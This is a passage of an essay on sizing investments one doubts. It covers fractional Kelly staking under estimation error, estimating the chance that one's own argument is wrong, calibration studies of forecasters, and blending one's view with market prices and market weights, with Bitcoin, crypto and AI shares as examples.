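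Even when errors are small and equally likely in both directions, people risk overbetting because they stake the most when their estimates are too high. Suppose a buyer sees many tickets, each with a true chance of 10%. Half the time she estimates 5% and buys nothing. The other half she estimates 15% and stakes 10.5%, twice the right amount. Her average growth is 0.5% per ticket she sees. If she always staked half of what the formula gives, she would still buy nothing at 5%, but at 15% she would stake 5.3%, the right amount, and her average growth would double to 1.0%.

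Baker and McHale's *Optimal betting under parameter uncertainty* (2013) shows more generally that a bettor who has only an estimate of the probability should stake less than the Kelly amount. In a simulation and on data from tennis betting, their shrunken stakes did better than the raw Kelly stakes. The right amount of shrinkage depends on how inaccurate the estimates are. Morse's *Fractional Kelly* reworks their model for a bet at even odds with a true 70% chance of winning. If the bettor's estimates have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, the best stake is about half Kelly, and if it is 5 points, the best stake is nearly full Kelly. The model assumes that a bettor whose estimate is low enough can bet on the other side, which the buyer of a ticket usually can't do. The example of the 5% and 15% estimates suggests that shrinking the stake helps her anyway.

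Other studies of betting also favor smaller stakes when probabilities are uncertain. Metel (2017), in *Kelly betting on horse races with uncertainty in probability estimates*, got the highest returns from a method that allowed for errors in the estimates and wagered much less than standard Kelly. *Modified Kelly Criteria* reports smaller stakes on sports bets after allowing for an unknown win probability *p*, though the size of the reduction depended a lot on how the researchers measured the loss from a mistake.

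*Never Go Full Kelly*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues for shrinking the stake. A commenter named Abram raised a good objection. He couldn't see why a person with logarithmic utility should do it. If *p* is her best estimate after taking everything into account, including her own record of mistakes, then the full Kelly stake for that *p* maximises her expected log wealth. Uncertainty about *p* is no reason to stake less, because for a single bet only the average probability matters.

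He is right about that, and so are Baker and McHale, because they are talking about different estimates. The buyer whose guesses come out at 5% or 15% when the truth is 10% would, if she knew this about herself, correct a guess of 15% down to 10% and then stake the full 5.3%. That is the same as half Kelly on the uncorrected guess. *The Axiomatic Trader* (2026) has a formula for the right fraction of the raw stake:

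fraction = *s*²/(*s*² + τ²),

where *s* is the spread of the true advantages among the bets on offer and τ is the typical error in estimating them. If the two are equal, the fraction is one half, and someone who stakes full Kelly on the raw estimate has no expected growth at all. If the errors are twice as large as the spread, the fraction is one fifth.

An investor should correct for error only once. If she has already lowered her estimate to allow for overconfidence, she shouldn't also halve the stake for that reason, though she may still halve it because she dislikes risk. Fractional Kelly has the same effect as averaging her own estimate with the probability implied by the price, so if she has already moved her estimate towards the market's, she has made that correction too.

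*Tackling estimation risk in Kelly investing using options* (Lillo, Mazzarisi and Tsaknaki, 2025) proposes a way to handle bad estimates without shrinking. In one of its simulations, a share either rises by half or falls by a third each round, with equal chances, and a bond pays 5%. The Kelly stake in the share is 20% of wealth. An investor who wrongly believes that the share either triples or falls to a third of its price stakes 46%, and his wealth grows more slowly than if he had kept it all in the bond.

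Lillo and colleagues then add put options, which pay when the share falls below a set price. If the investor's estimates are right, options make no difference to how fast his money grows, since he can get the same payoffs from the share and the bond. If the swings are larger than he thinks, a portfolio that buys enough puts does better than the share alone, and if they are smaller, one that holds few puts or sells them does better. They split the money between one portfolio of each type. In the long run the better portfolio outgrows the other, so the whole grows as fast as that one.

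This is clever, but it offers little to someone who doubts an asset. In the simulations, the mixture did well over 300 rounds but did not beat its two parts over five, and an investor in a single speculative asset is closer to the five-round case. The simulations also only cover errors about the size of the swings and keep the chance of a rise at one half, whereas the doubter mainly worries about that chance.

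### How people size bets in practice

People find sizing hard even when they know the odds exactly. In *Rational Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, Haghani and Dewey (2017) gave 61 people $25 each and half an hour, enough for about 300 flips, to bet on a simulated coin that they were told would come up heads 60% of the time. Most were students of economics and finance or young professionals at finance firms. The players could bet any amount on either side and keep what they had at the end, up to a $250 limit, which they learned about only when they got close to it.

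The Kelly strategy was to bet 20% of the balance on heads each time. In Haghani and Dewey's simulations, a player who consistently bet between 10% and 20% had a 95% chance of reaching the limit. Of the actual players, 21% reached it, 28% went bust, and a third finished with less than they started with. The average payout was $91.

The average bet was a sensible 15% of the balance, but players swung between tiny bets and enormous ones. Eighteen of them staked everything on a single flip, and some of those bet it on tails. Several raised their bets after losing to win the money back. Two thirds bet on tails at some point, and those who did so most often tended to do it after a run of heads.

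Only five of the 61 had heard of Kelly's rule, and it didn't help two of them much. Haghani and Dewey found the rule in none of the finance courses they looked at from five leading business schools, and they wondered whether Samuelson's criticism was the reason. They acknowledge that Kelly isn't strictly the best strategy in this game. The limit is a reason to bet less, and a player could bet more because $25 is a trivial part of anyone's wealth. Some players may also have been playing for fun, but none of this justifies betting everything on tails.

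Investors with real money at stake seem to make the opposite mistake and hardly adjust their holdings to their opinions. Giglio and colleagues (2021) surveyed clients of the fund company Vanguard every two months from February 2017 to June 2020 and matched 46,419 responses to the clients' accounts. Respondents held an average of $520,000 at Vanguard, about two thirds of it in shares. Only 2.5% to 4% of people contacted for the first time responded, and they were richer and traded more than those who didn't.

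Investors who expected the stock market to return one percentage point more over the next year than others did held, on average, only 0.69 percentage points more of their accounts in shares. With a γ of 4 and a standard deviation of 20%, Merton's formula predicts 6.25 points. It gives 0.69 only if γ is 36, and with a γ that high people would hold hardly any shares.

In the survey, a tenth of responses gave an expected return of −1% or less, and a tenth gave 10% or more. Under Merton's formula, the shareholdings of people at those two levels would differ by nearly 70 percentage points, but under the measured relationship they differ by about 8. Someone who expects to lose money on shares should, on that forecast alone, own none, but on the survey's averages he would still have well over half of his account in them.

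Part of this is noise in the answers, and the effect rose to about 1.2 points when Giglio and colleagues corrected for it. Taxes on selling and inattention account for more. Among people who traded often, checked their accounts often and felt extremely confident in their forecasts, the effect was about 3.6 points, though that estimate is imprecise. A person can also be gloomy about the next year and hopeful about the next ten. But many investors who own something they doubt probably never chose the size of the holding. They bought it when they had a higher opinion of it, or it came with a default fund, and they haven't got round to selling.

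## Estimating the chance that one is wrong

To choose the size of a doubtful holding, an investor needs a probability of success that allows for mistakes in his own reasoning. The chance that the asset pays is different from the chance that he is wrong, though investors often use the second as a shortcut for the first. For the ticket, the difference can decide whether he should buy.

### Being wrong does not make the ticket pay

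Suppose a ticket costs 1 and pays 20 if it wins, and an investor is 90% sure that the seller has no money to pay winners. If he treats the other 10% as his chance of winning, he values the ticket at 2 and buys it. But some tickets lose even when the seller can pay. If 30% of such a seller's tickets win, the investor's chance of being paid is 30% of 10%, or 3%. The ticket is then worth 0.6 to him, and he should not buy it. If 60% win, his chance is 6%, just above the break-even chance of 5%, and the ticket is worth 1.2.

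The full calculation is

chance of success = (chance of success if the argument is sound × chance that it is sound) + (chance of success if it is unsound × chance that it is unsound).

With the 30% figure, this comes to 0 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1, or 0.03.

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) used the same formula in *Probing the Improbable* to criticise estimates of catastrophic risks. They pointed out that when an expert calculates the chance of a disaster, the result is the chance of disaster assuming the expert's argument is sound. In their example, a report puts the chance at one in a billion. Suppose there is a one in a thousand chance that the report has a serious flaw, and a one in a thousand chance of disaster if it does. The overall chance is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw.

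If the investor's argument is right, the ticket is worthless. The table shows the chance that it pays, allowing for the possibility that he is wrong. Buying is justified only if the ticket's chance of paying is above 5%.

| Chance that his argument is unsound | Pays 10% of the time if unsound | Pays 30% | Pays 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.5% | 1.5% | 3% |
| 10% | 1% | 3% | 6% |
| 20% | 2% | 6% | 12% |
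| 40% | 4% | 12% | 24% |

Mistaking a 10% chance of error for a 10% chance of winning can lose money even when the ticket is a good buy. If the ticket's true chance of winning is 6%, the Kelly stake is about 1.1% of wealth. An investor who makes this mistake stakes 5.3%, about five times too much, and over many such tickets loses an average of about 0.9% of his wealth on each.

An estimate of zero can only be too low, but the buyer who puts the ticket's chance at 4% could be wrong in either direction. Suppose he too gives his reasoning a 10% chance of being unsound. If the ticket would then have a 14% chance of paying, his overall figure rises to 5% and he breaks even. If it would instead have no chance, because he overlooked that the draw is rigged, the overall figure falls to 3.6%. Doubt about his reasoning therefore raises his estimate only if he has some reason to think that his mistakes,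 if he has made any, run towards pessimism.

### What to expect if the argument fails

Ord and colleagues thought the hardest part of the formula to estimate was the chance of the event if the argument is unsound. Scott Alexander (2010), in *Confidence levels inside and outside an argument*, suggested using whatever one would have believed without the argument. He imagined an election model that gives the incumbent a 999,999,999 in a billion chance of winning. Somebody may have made a programming error, so a person who relies on the model should be much less confident than that. The error could also have made the figure too low, but Alexander would put the chance at 50% without the model, so any weakness in the model should move him back towards 50%.

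This limits how far an argument can lower a probability. Alexander noted that if one is only 99% sure an argument is sound, it can lower the probability at most a hundredfold. At 90%, the limit is tenfold. So the ticket is worth buying only if the investor would have given it at least a 50% chance of paying before he knew anything about the seller's finances. Few people would give those odds to a ticket that costs a twentieth of its prize, and the price is some evidence against it. If he would have started at 8%, he ends at 0.8%, which is below the 5% he needs to break even.

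The starting estimate depends on what an investor compares the asset with. Alexander used 50% for an election candidate, then added in a footnote that incumbents in Congress win about 90% of the time. Somebody who doubts Bitcoin could compare it with every cryptocurrency ever launched, many of which are now nearly worthless, or with the few that have kept a large value for ten years. These comparisons would give very different estimates, and I think neither is obviously the right one.

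Going back to the starting figure is sometimes too pessimistic, because the fact that proves a doubt wrong can also improve the asset's chances. An investor might doubt a coin because he expects no large bank will ever hold it. If he is wrong, large banks do hold it, and its chances are better than they looked before he considered banks. If he instead doubts it because he distrusts its programmers, and they turn out to be competent, he has learned much less about whether anyone will want the coin.

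A second argument for the same conclusion further lowers the chance of being wrong if the two can fail separately. Ord and colleagues praised a safety study of the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, in which two physicists gave three separate reasons why it would not destroy the Earth with a black hole. An investor with two unrelated arguments, each 90% likely to be sound, faces a 1% chance that both fail. If the ticket has a 60% chance of winning when the arguments fail, the second argument lowers its overall chance from 6% to 0.6%. In practice, two complaints about an asset often rest on the same assumption. For example, "nobody uses it" and "it earns nothing" are nearly the same argument.

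### What being wrong would pay

An investor knows what a lottery ticket with one prize would pay if it won. With most assets he doesn't know the payoff, and he needs to estimate it as well as his chance of being wrong to judge what a stake is worth. Suppose he thinks a token has a 90% chance of becoming worthless and a 10% chance of rising. A stake of 1 is worth 0.2 on average if the token would double, 1 if it would rise tenfold, so that he breaks even, and 10 if it would rise a hundredfold.

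When an investor doubts an asset because of its price, the gain if he is wrong is usually modest. Say he is 80% sure that AI shares are too expensive and will return 5% a year less than a safe asset. If he is wrong, they are perhaps most likely to be fairly priced and return 6% a year more than the safe asset. His expected excess return is 0.8 × (−5%) + 0.2 × 6%, or −2.8% a year, so he should hold none unless the shares protect him against something else. To justify holding any for their return, he would need more than about a 45% chance of being wrong, or a reason to expect the shares to beat the safe asset by more than about 20% a year if he is.

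Cuban's "just in case I'm wrong" specifies neither the probability that he is wrong nor the payoff if he is. Even if the consumer applications he hoped for arrive, they might run on a new blockchain and do little for the price of the coins he kept. The coins might also rise without those applications, as Bitcoin did in 2024, when its price more than doubled.

### How often confident people are wrong

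Even finance professionals leave too little room for error in their forecasts. Ben-David, Graham and Harvey (2013), in *Managerial Miscalibration*, surveyed American finance executives, most of them chief financial officers, every quarter from June 2001 to March 2011. The executives forecast the next year's return on the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. They also gave a low figure that the return had a 1 in 10 chance of falling below, and a high figure that it had a 1 in 10 chance of exceeding. The actual return should fall between the two figures 80% of the time. It did so for 36.3% of the 13,346 forecasts, and for only 59% even in the calmest quarters.

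Everyone who answered in the same quarter was forecasting the same return, so the survey contains at most 40 separate tests, and the period included two crashes. Bad luck may therefore explain part of the 36.3%. It can't explain why the ranges were so narrow. They averaged 14.5 percentage points, while the middle 80% of actual yearly returns spanned 42.2. Only 3.4% of the executives gave a range wider than 42.2 points.

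Merton's formula for the size of a stake divides by the variance. A range 2.9 times too narrow implies a variance about 8.5 times too small, so an investor who trusted it would put more than eight times too much into shares, even if his average forecast were exactly right.

Experience makes forecasters slightly less overconfident. *The Persistence of Miscalibration* (Boutros, Ben-David and colleagues, 2020) followed individual finance chiefs through 14,800 forecasts over 12 years. Their average forecasts weren't biased, and they widened their ranges after a miss, but the ranges stayed much too narrow. Economists do no better. *Professional forecasters can't forecast* (Irish Times, 2024) describes a study of 16,559 economic forecasts made since 1968. The experts were 53% confident on average but right 23% of the time. When they were 100% confident, they were right about two thirds of the time.

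The largest recent study covers yes-or-no probability judgments, which are closer to the ticket. Friedman (2025), in *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, collected 63,130 estimates from 1,894 military and civilian security officials from more than forty NATO allies and partners. Each official estimated the chance that each of 30 to 40 statements was true, such as that NATO members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined. Statements given a 90% chance were true 57% of the time, and statements given a 10% chance were true 32% of the time. Firstlinks, an Australian investment site that applied the results to investors, adds that when officials were certain a statement was false, it was true a quarter of the time. About two thirds of the officials would have scored better by answering 50% to every question.

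Ordinary people also overestimate the accuracy of their own forecasts, even when they have money at stake and can see the odds. Filiz, Kirchhoff and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence, Overconfidence, and Exposure in Financial Market Decisions*, asked 402 Americans to forecast the next week's price change for 25 large companies. For each share, participants chose one of five ranges and were shown that each range had come up in roughly a fifth of the past 100 weeks. Guessing would get about five forecasts right. The median woman expected to get 10 right and the median man 12, although participants would have earned $5 for predicting their own score correctly. In all, 390 of the 402 overestimated their score. For 23 of the 25 shares, the most popular choice was the range with the highest past frequency. Many participants therefore seem to have used the frequencies to make their picks but forgotten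 them when estimating their score.

Putting these error rates straight into the formula is a mistake, because overconfidence would then justify buying nearly anything one doubts. If people who are "90% sure" are right 57% of the time, the investor who is 90% sure the ticket is worthless has a 43% chance of being wrong. If the ticket has a 30% chance of winning in that case, its overall chance of paying is 13%.

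I doubt the figures transfer like that. Friedman's officials answered quickly, from intuition, and he says that the results measure only their first impressions. More importantly, a correction for overconfidence should move an estimate towards how often such things happen. That was evidently somewhere in the middle of the scale for the officials' statements, but it is close to zero for long shots, so an investor who pulled all his estimates towards 50% would buy a lot of assets that turn out to be worthless. The participants in Filiz and colleagues' experiment were overconfident about succeeding, so correcting their mistake means expecting less from a favourite pick, which gives no support to a disliked one.

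### Ways to discipline the number

Base rates can help estimate the chance that an argument is unsound. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 0.1% and 1% of scientific papers would be retracted if every journal faced as much scrutiny as the top ones. They treat this as a minimum, since a seriously flawed paper may never be retracted. They also cite audits that found errors in about 88% of spreadsheets. An investor's private case against an asset, which no referee has read, is surely less reliable than a published paper. Putting its chance of error at 1% is therefore hard to defend, and even 10% may be too low.

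Splitting the argument into steps usually raises one's estimate of the chance that it is wrong. Someone might reason that an asset which pays no income needs a steady supply of new buyers, that this coin's buyers are all speculators, that speculators lose interest within a few years, and so on. If five such steps are independent and each is 95% likely to hold, the whole argument is only 77% likely to hold. Ord and colleagues recommend checking the background theory, the model of the particular case and the arithmetic separately, because people can get one right and another badly wrong. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test understood the physics, but their model left out the decay of one of the materials, so the bomb yielded 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8.

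The most direct check is to write down forecasts with probabilities and dates, then score them later. Friedman used the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't). Lower is better, and a person who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

Twenty forecasts are enough to expose serious overconfidence. Suppose an investor makes twenty predictions at 90% confidence. If he is well calibrated, he should get about two wrong, and he has only a 1% chance of getting six or more wrong. If he is as overconfident as Friedman's officials, he should get about nine wrong. But it would take several hundred forecasts to tell a true error rate of 10% from one of 15%, and no investor will ever have a record good enough to show whether his 4% should have been 6%. Alexander wrote in a comment under his post that he had tested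 himself this way and got two out of ten questions wrong at the 96% level. A perfectly calibrated person would do that badly about 6% of the time, so the result suggests overconfidence but doesn't prove it.

Knowing about overconfidence also helps somewhat. Friedman gave a random half of some groups an explanation, about two minutes long, of how overconfident earlier officials had been. Their average Brier score was 0.274, against 0.291 for the other half, and nearly all of the improvement came from stating less certainty. They still did worse than if they had answered 50% throughout.

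An investor can also decide in advance what would change his mind. A forecast such as "Fewer than ten million people will be using this program every month by the end of 2028" would show him whether he was wrong and which part of his argument failed, whereas "Crypto is disappointing" is too vague for any news to disprove. Cuban's hope for smart contracts was nearly as testable as the first forecast, since he could see that the applications hadn't arrived, though he doesn't seem to have set a date. Asking someone else to argue the other side also helps. Ord and colleagues suggest having a team of devil's advocates attack a risk assessment, partly because people who want a particular answer tend to build models that produce it.

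### Whether the number is invented

The obvious objection is that an investor who already wants to keep a little of an asset can always find a probability that justifies it. A Kelly bettor needs about a 6% chance of winning to put 1% of his money in the ticket. He can get that by assuming a 10% chance that he is wrong and a 60% chance of winning if he is. Had he assumed 45% instead of 60%, the result would have been 4.5% and he would have bought nothing, yet he probably has no evidence that favours one figure over the other. A commenter on the original version of Alexander's post thought that lottery players reason this way. They know that a fair draw is a bad bet, but they allow a small chance that luck or divine justice will tilt it in their favour, and if they put that chance at 1%, the ticket looks like a good bet.

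Some critics would drop such numbers altogether. The blog post *Critical Rationalism and Bayesian Epistemology* recommends choosing whichever idea best survives criticism, and quotes Alexander as an opponent who thinks people can use probabilities without a well-defined model. Criticism is a good way to find the flaw in an argument, but the investor still has to hold some amount, even if it is zero. Any amount he picks fits some estimates of the odds and not others, and leaving the estimate unstated makes it harder to criticise.

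The objection is more damaging when the investor's doubt has no particular content. *The false confidence theorem and Bayesian reasoning* uses the phrase "uncertainty is not evidence". If the investor has no idea whether the ticket's chance is 1 in 10 or 1 in 10,000, his ignorance is not evidence for the higher figure. A commenter on *When (not) to use probabilities* argued similarly that a vague chance of disaster from the collider is best treated as noise unless someone can show that running it is predictably worse than not running it. A general worry about being wrong applies just as well to the thousands of assets the investor doesn't own. If it justified 1% in this one, it would justify 1% in each of a hundred others, and he would have nothing left for the investments he believes in.

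General humility can also make a good estimate worse. In the exchange where Alexander reported his test, another commenter recalled giving a 0.1% chance that Amanda Knox, an American student convicted of murder in Italy, was guilty. He had studied the case in detail, but he backed away from the figure after other people called it too confident without pointing to any mistake in his reasoning. He later thought he should have kept it, and Italy's highest court cleared Knox in 2015. *Advancing Certainty*, a post on the same forum, sensibly argues that anyone who thinks a probability is too low needs better reasons for that than there are for thinking otherwise.

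An investor can test whether he made up his estimate to justify the holding. He can write the estimate down before he works out the break-even probability, or ask a friend who doesn't know the price to estimate both inputs. He can apply the same 10% chance of error to the assets he likes, which should make him hold less of them. He can also decide now at what price he would sell. If he believes the ticket has a 6% chance, he should be willing to sell it at any price above 1.2. If the price rises to 1.5 and his estimate rises to 8% though nothing else has changed, he is adjusting the estimate to fit the holding.

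## How much the market price should count

The investor who raised his estimate from 6% to 8% when the ticket's price rose to 1.5 was partly right. A higher price means that other people will pay more for the ticket, and they may know something he doesn't. But 1.5 is the break-even price for a 7.5% chance. Any weighted average of that and his own 6% would fall between the two, so the price can't explain the 8%.

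### Why a price is evidence

Many people's opinions go into a price, and each of those people loses money by being wrong. Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock (2012), in *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors*, worked out how the opinions combine in a simple market where people can bet either for or against an event and everyone stakes the Kelly amount. They write the price as a break-even probability, *m*, which is 5% for the ticket. If a trader has a share *w* of all the money in the market and puts the chance at *p*, the number of tickets he wants is proportional to

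*w* × (*p* − *m*),

where a negative number means that he sells. Buying and selling balance when these amounts add up to zero across all traders, and that happens only if

*m* = *w*₁*p*₁ + *w*₂*p*₂ + …

The price is therefore the average of the traders' beliefs, weighted by their wealth. If the buyer who puts the probability at 10% has a sixth of the money and the buyer who puts it at 4% has the rest, the price is 5%.

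The weights shift as bets are won and lost. At a price of 5%, the trader who puts the chance at 10% doubles her wealth if the ticket pays and loses 5.3% of it if the ticket fails. The trader who puts it at 4%, and sold her the tickets, loses a fifth of his wealth or gains about 1%. Over many bets, money flows to the people with better estimates, and the price moves towards their opinions. Beygelzimer and colleagues prove that the market's total logarithmic loss exceeds that of a trader who began with a share *w* of the money by at most ln(1/*w*). For a trader who began with 1%, that is 4.6 in total, or less than 0.005 per bet over a thousand bets. If such a market were easy to beat, people with better estimates would probably have won enough money already to move the price.

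In ProbabilitySports, an online forecasting contest, the plain average of everyone's forecasts beat 99.7% of the participants. This is evidence for averaging opinions in general, but weaker evidence about prices, because rich people influence prices more than poor people do.

### Agreeing to disagree

Game theory has a more radical argument for deferring to other people. Aumann (1976), in *Agreeing to Disagree*, proved that if two people have the same priors (their beliefs before either saw private evidence), and their current probabilities for an event are common knowledge, those probabilities must be equal. Common knowledge means that each knows both probabilities, knows that the other knows them, and so on without end.

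Suppose the 10% buyer and the 4% buyer both started at 5%, then she looked into the seller's finances and he looked into the rules of the draw. Her evidence roughly doubled the odds, and his cut them by about a fifth. When he hears her 10%, he can work out how strong her evidence was, and she can do the same with his 4%. If their evidence is unrelated, both should arrive at about 8.1%, which is above the midpoint of 7% because her evidence was stronger. Tyler Cowen and Robin Hanson explain the theorem similarly in a passage quoted by Econlib, saying that another person's opinion is a powerful summary of everything that person knows.

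Paul Milgrom and Nancy Stokey applied this idea to trade in 1982. In their model, people share the same priors and already hold portfolios that suit them, so nobody needs cash or wants to shed a risk. One of them then gets private information and offers to sell. The others know that only bad news could prompt the offer, so they refuse it at any price the seller would accept. Beygelzimer and colleagues conclude that a rational bettor facing rational opponents should stake nothing, because the price is at least as informative as her own belief.

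People do trade, so some of the assumptions must fail. Many sellers need the money, and many buyers aren't especially rational. People also start from different beliefs. Two investors may have read the same material on whether an asset that earns no income can keep its value for fifty years and still disagree because they began with different views about human nature. Aumann's theorem doesn't require either to change his mind, though neither has an obvious reason to think his own starting point is better.

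The source of a doubt therefore matters a great deal. Cuban complains that smart contracts never produced the applications he expected. Anybody can see that, so the people who set the price have already had the chance to take it into account. He may still be better than most crypto holders at judging what it means, but the evidence on how people rate their own forecasts gives good reason to be careful about assuming he has that skill.

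### Averaging one's belief with the price

Most investors will want to give the market price some weight without adopting it as their own estimate. A fractional Kelly bettor already does this, even if she doesn't intend to, as Beygelzimer and colleagues show in a short proof.

Written in terms of the price, the Kelly stake is (*p* − *m*)/(1 − *m*). For the 10% buyer that is 0.05/0.95, or 5.3%, as before. A bettor who stakes only a fraction λ of this amount stakes

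λ(*p* − *m*)/(1 − *m*).

A second bettor stakes the full Kelly amount, but her belief is a mixture, *p*′ = λ*p* + (1 − λ)*m*. Then *p*′ − *m* = λ(*p* − *m*), so her stake, (*p*′ − *m*)/(1 − *m*), is the same as the first bettor's.

A half-Kelly bettor stakes the same amount as a full-Kelly bettor who gives her own opinion and the market price equal weight. If her own estimate is 10% and the price is 5%, the average is 7.5% and the stake is 0.025/0.95, or 2.6% of her bankroll.

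Under the same formula, giving weight to the market price can shrink a pessimist's bet against an asset but never turn it into a bet in favour. Suppose a man with 100 puts the ticket's chance at 3% and can sell tickets as well as buy them. The full Kelly amount has him sell about 2.1 tickets, on which he would lose 40 if they paid. If he gives the price half the weight, his belief becomes 4%, which is still below the 5% implied by the price, so he sells about 1.05 tickets and risks 20. His bet reaches zero only when he ignores his own opinion altogether. If he can't sell tickets, he should hold none, however much he trusts the price.

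Someone who buys a ticket "just in case I'm wrong" gains nothing on average if being wrong means that the other buyers are right, because the ticket is then worth exactly what it costs. To justify buying, he has to think that the chance of winning may be well above what the price implies, as it was for the investor whose ticket had a 60% chance of winning if his argument against the seller failed.

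The reasoning behind Aumann's theorem gives an exception. Suppose the man started at 1%, then found favourable evidence that nobody else has, which raised his estimate to 3%. If the other buyers also started at 1% and reached 5% on separate evidence, the combined evidence implies about 14%, and he should buy. But few people who doubt an asset are in this position, because their doubt usually comes from an objection to it.

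Beygelzimer and colleagues suggest setting the weights by treating each belief as if it rested on a number of past trials. If hers rests on 10 similar tickets and the market's on 40, her own opinion gets a fifth of the weight. Her 10% estimate then becomes 6%, and her stake about 1.1%. In most real cases the counts are guesses. They should exclude any evidence she shares with the market, including the price itself if she looked at it before settling on 10%.

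They also propose adjusting the weight according to the results of her bets. She could put half her money aside and bet the full Kelly amount with the other half, without moving money between the two. If the ticket pays, the betting half doubles and the weight on her opinion rises from one half to two thirds. Twenty losses in a row would cut it to about a quarter. Such a run has a 36% chance if the price is right and a 12% chance if she is. She can never lose more than half her money this way, but the method needs a long series of bets.

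### Starting from the market weight

An investor who defers completely to the market price would not bet on the ticket at all, but would own some shares or coins. Every bet on an event has a matching bet against it, so bets cancel out, whereas someone has to own every share and coin that exists. This investor would hold each asset in proportion to its *market weight*, its share of the total value of all investable assets. Someone who holds less than that, or none, is *underweight*.

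Fischer Black and Robert Litterman built a method for choosing portfolios on this idea. It starts from the expected returns at which investors who all held the same views would willingly own all the assets in the market. In *Global Portfolio Optimization* (1992), they call these returns "neutral starting points". The investor then adds as few or as many of her own opinions as she likes and states how sure she is of each.

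The usual way to choose a portfolio is to feed expected returns into a formula like Merton's, but small changes in those expectations can change the result drastically. *Global Asset Allocation With Equities, Bonds, and Currencies* (Black and Litterman, 1991) gives the example of an investor who starts with the market's portfolio, which has 29.7% in American shares. She then lowers her forecast for those shares over three months from a 3.3% rise to 2.7%, and expects American bonds to do a little better than before. Under the formula, she should now put 113% of her money in American bonds and bet against American shares with 31%. If she can't bet against anything, she should own no American shares at all. Her mild doubt has such a large effect because the formula treats her opinion as certain.

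Black and Litterman treat both the market's expected return and the investor's as uncertain estimates, and average them. For a single asset that moves independently of everything else she owns, the weight on her own view has the same form as the fraction for shrinking a raw Kelly stake:

*u*²/(*u*² + *v*²),

where *u* is the uncertainty in the market's figure and *v* is the uncertainty in hers.

Suppose an asset has a market weight of 2% and a standard deviation of 50% a year, and investors have a risk aversion (γ) of 4. Merton's formula implies that investors who hold 2% of their wealth in it expect an excess return of 0.02 × 4 × 0.25, or 2% a year. A doubter who expects an excess return of zero would hold none on his own opinion. If he trusts the market's estimate as much as his own, he averages 0% and 2% to get 1%, and holds 1% of his wealth in the asset. A gloomier doubter, who expects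 an excess return of −4% a year, would bet against the asset on his own opinion, with a position of −4% of his wealth. His average with the market is −1%, so he holds none if he can't or won't sell short.

The table gives the blended holding for different opinions and different amounts of self-trust.

| Holding he would choose on his own opinion | Own view gets 25% of the weight | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
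| 0% | 1.5% | 1% | 0.5% |
| −2% | 1% | 0% | −1% |
| −4% | 0.5% | −1% | −2.5% |
| −8% | −0.5% | −3% | −5.5% |

A small holding in an asset one doubts can therefore be reasonable. The pessimist with the ticket got a different answer because the ticket's price was exactly the average of people's beliefs, so buying it was a fair bet if the others were right and a bad one if he was right. The owners of a risky asset, however, expect to be paid for the risk. If they are right, the doubter can expect to earn something by joining them, so averaging his view with theirs can leave him with a positive expected return. The same would be true of the ticket if it sold for 1 while its owners put the chance at 7%. A man who thought the chance was 4% and gave their estimate the same weight as his own would arrive at 5.5%, and should buy a little.

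An investor who merely thinks an asset will do no better than cash should keep some of it unless he trusts his own judgment completely. If he thinks it will lose money, he needs to weigh the loss he expects against the return the market expects, taking into account how sure he is.

An opinion about one asset should also change an investor's holdings of others that move with it. In one of Black and Litterman's examples, three closely linked assets each have an expected excess return of 1%. An investor becomes certain that the first will beat the second by 2 points. Their method raises her expected return for the first to 3.9%, and for the third to 2.9%, even though she had no opinion about the third. The same applies to negative opinions, so an investor who lowers her expected return for one maker of AI chips should probably lower it for the company's suppliers too.

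### Bitcoin's market weight

*Global Market Portfolio 2026*, a report from the asset manager State Street (Dodard and Le, 2026), estimates that everything investors can own, excluding cash, was worth $221 trillion at the end of March 2026. Shares made up 45% of that and gold 6.1%. The total excludes cryptocurrencies, which were then worth $2.4 trillion, including $1.3 trillion of Bitcoin. Including them gives Bitcoin a market weight of about 0.6% and all crypto about 1.1%.

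Both figures have since fallen. Crypto lost more than $420 billion, or about a fifth of its value, in the week to 5 December (Berkowitz, 2026, *Crypto collapse wipes out $200 billion in a day*). The next day, Bitcoin accounted for 54.8% of the remaining $1.71 trillion (EconoTimes, 2026, *Bitcoin Gains 11.83% as Crypto Market Value Climbs to $1.71 Trillion*), or about $0.94 trillion. If other assets are worth roughly what they were in March, Bitcoin's market weight is about 0.4% and crypto's about 0.8%.

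These numbers depend on what one counts. Dodard and Le count only the shares that outside investors can buy, about $99 trillion out of $142 trillion. The Bitcoin figure covers every coin, including those whose owners have lost the keys, so the same rule would reduce its weight.

Someone who limits Bitcoin to 1% of her money because she doubts it thus holds more than twice the market weight, so she is betting in its favour relative to other investors. When Casares recommended 1% in 2019, that was more than ten times the market weight. Bitcoin was then worth about $70 billion, and State Street's figures imply that investable assets totalled around $120 trillion at the end of 2017. Someone who would otherwise own no Bitcoin, but who trusts the market price as much as his own judgement, should hold about 0.2%. With savings of 100,000, that is 200, which is hardly worth the trouble of opening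 an account.

For Cuban, the market weight comes to about $4 million of Bitcoin, or nearly $8 million of crypto in total, per billion dollars of wealth. His "millions of dollars worth" could easily be less than a billionaire with no opinion about crypto would own. If it is, his holding fits his pessimism quite well and needs no special argument.

With AI shares the same reasoning can produce a large position. If they made up 10% of the market portfolio, an investor who would rather own none, but trusts the market equally, would hold 5%. That is a big cut from the market weight, though few people would call it a small stake. (Professional fund managers have another reason to stay near the market weight, because clients compare their results with it.)

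### When the price reflects the optimists

The strongest argument against trusting a price is that it may not reflect the views of pessimists, a point the economist Edward Miller made in 1977. To bet against a share, an investor usually has to sell it short, which means borrowing it, selling it, and buying it back later. When this is difficult or expensive, people who think the share is overpriced stay away, and the price depends on the most optimistic investors.

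Suppose ten people are equally rich, and five put the ticket's chance at 2% and five at 8%. If everyone can buy and sell freely, the price is 1, which matches the average belief of 5%. If nobody can sell short and only a few tickets exist, the five optimists bid against one another until the price is close to 1.6. Someone who took that price as the general opinion would think the average belief was close to 8%. The error grows with the amount of disagreement, because the optimists' estimates are then further above the average.

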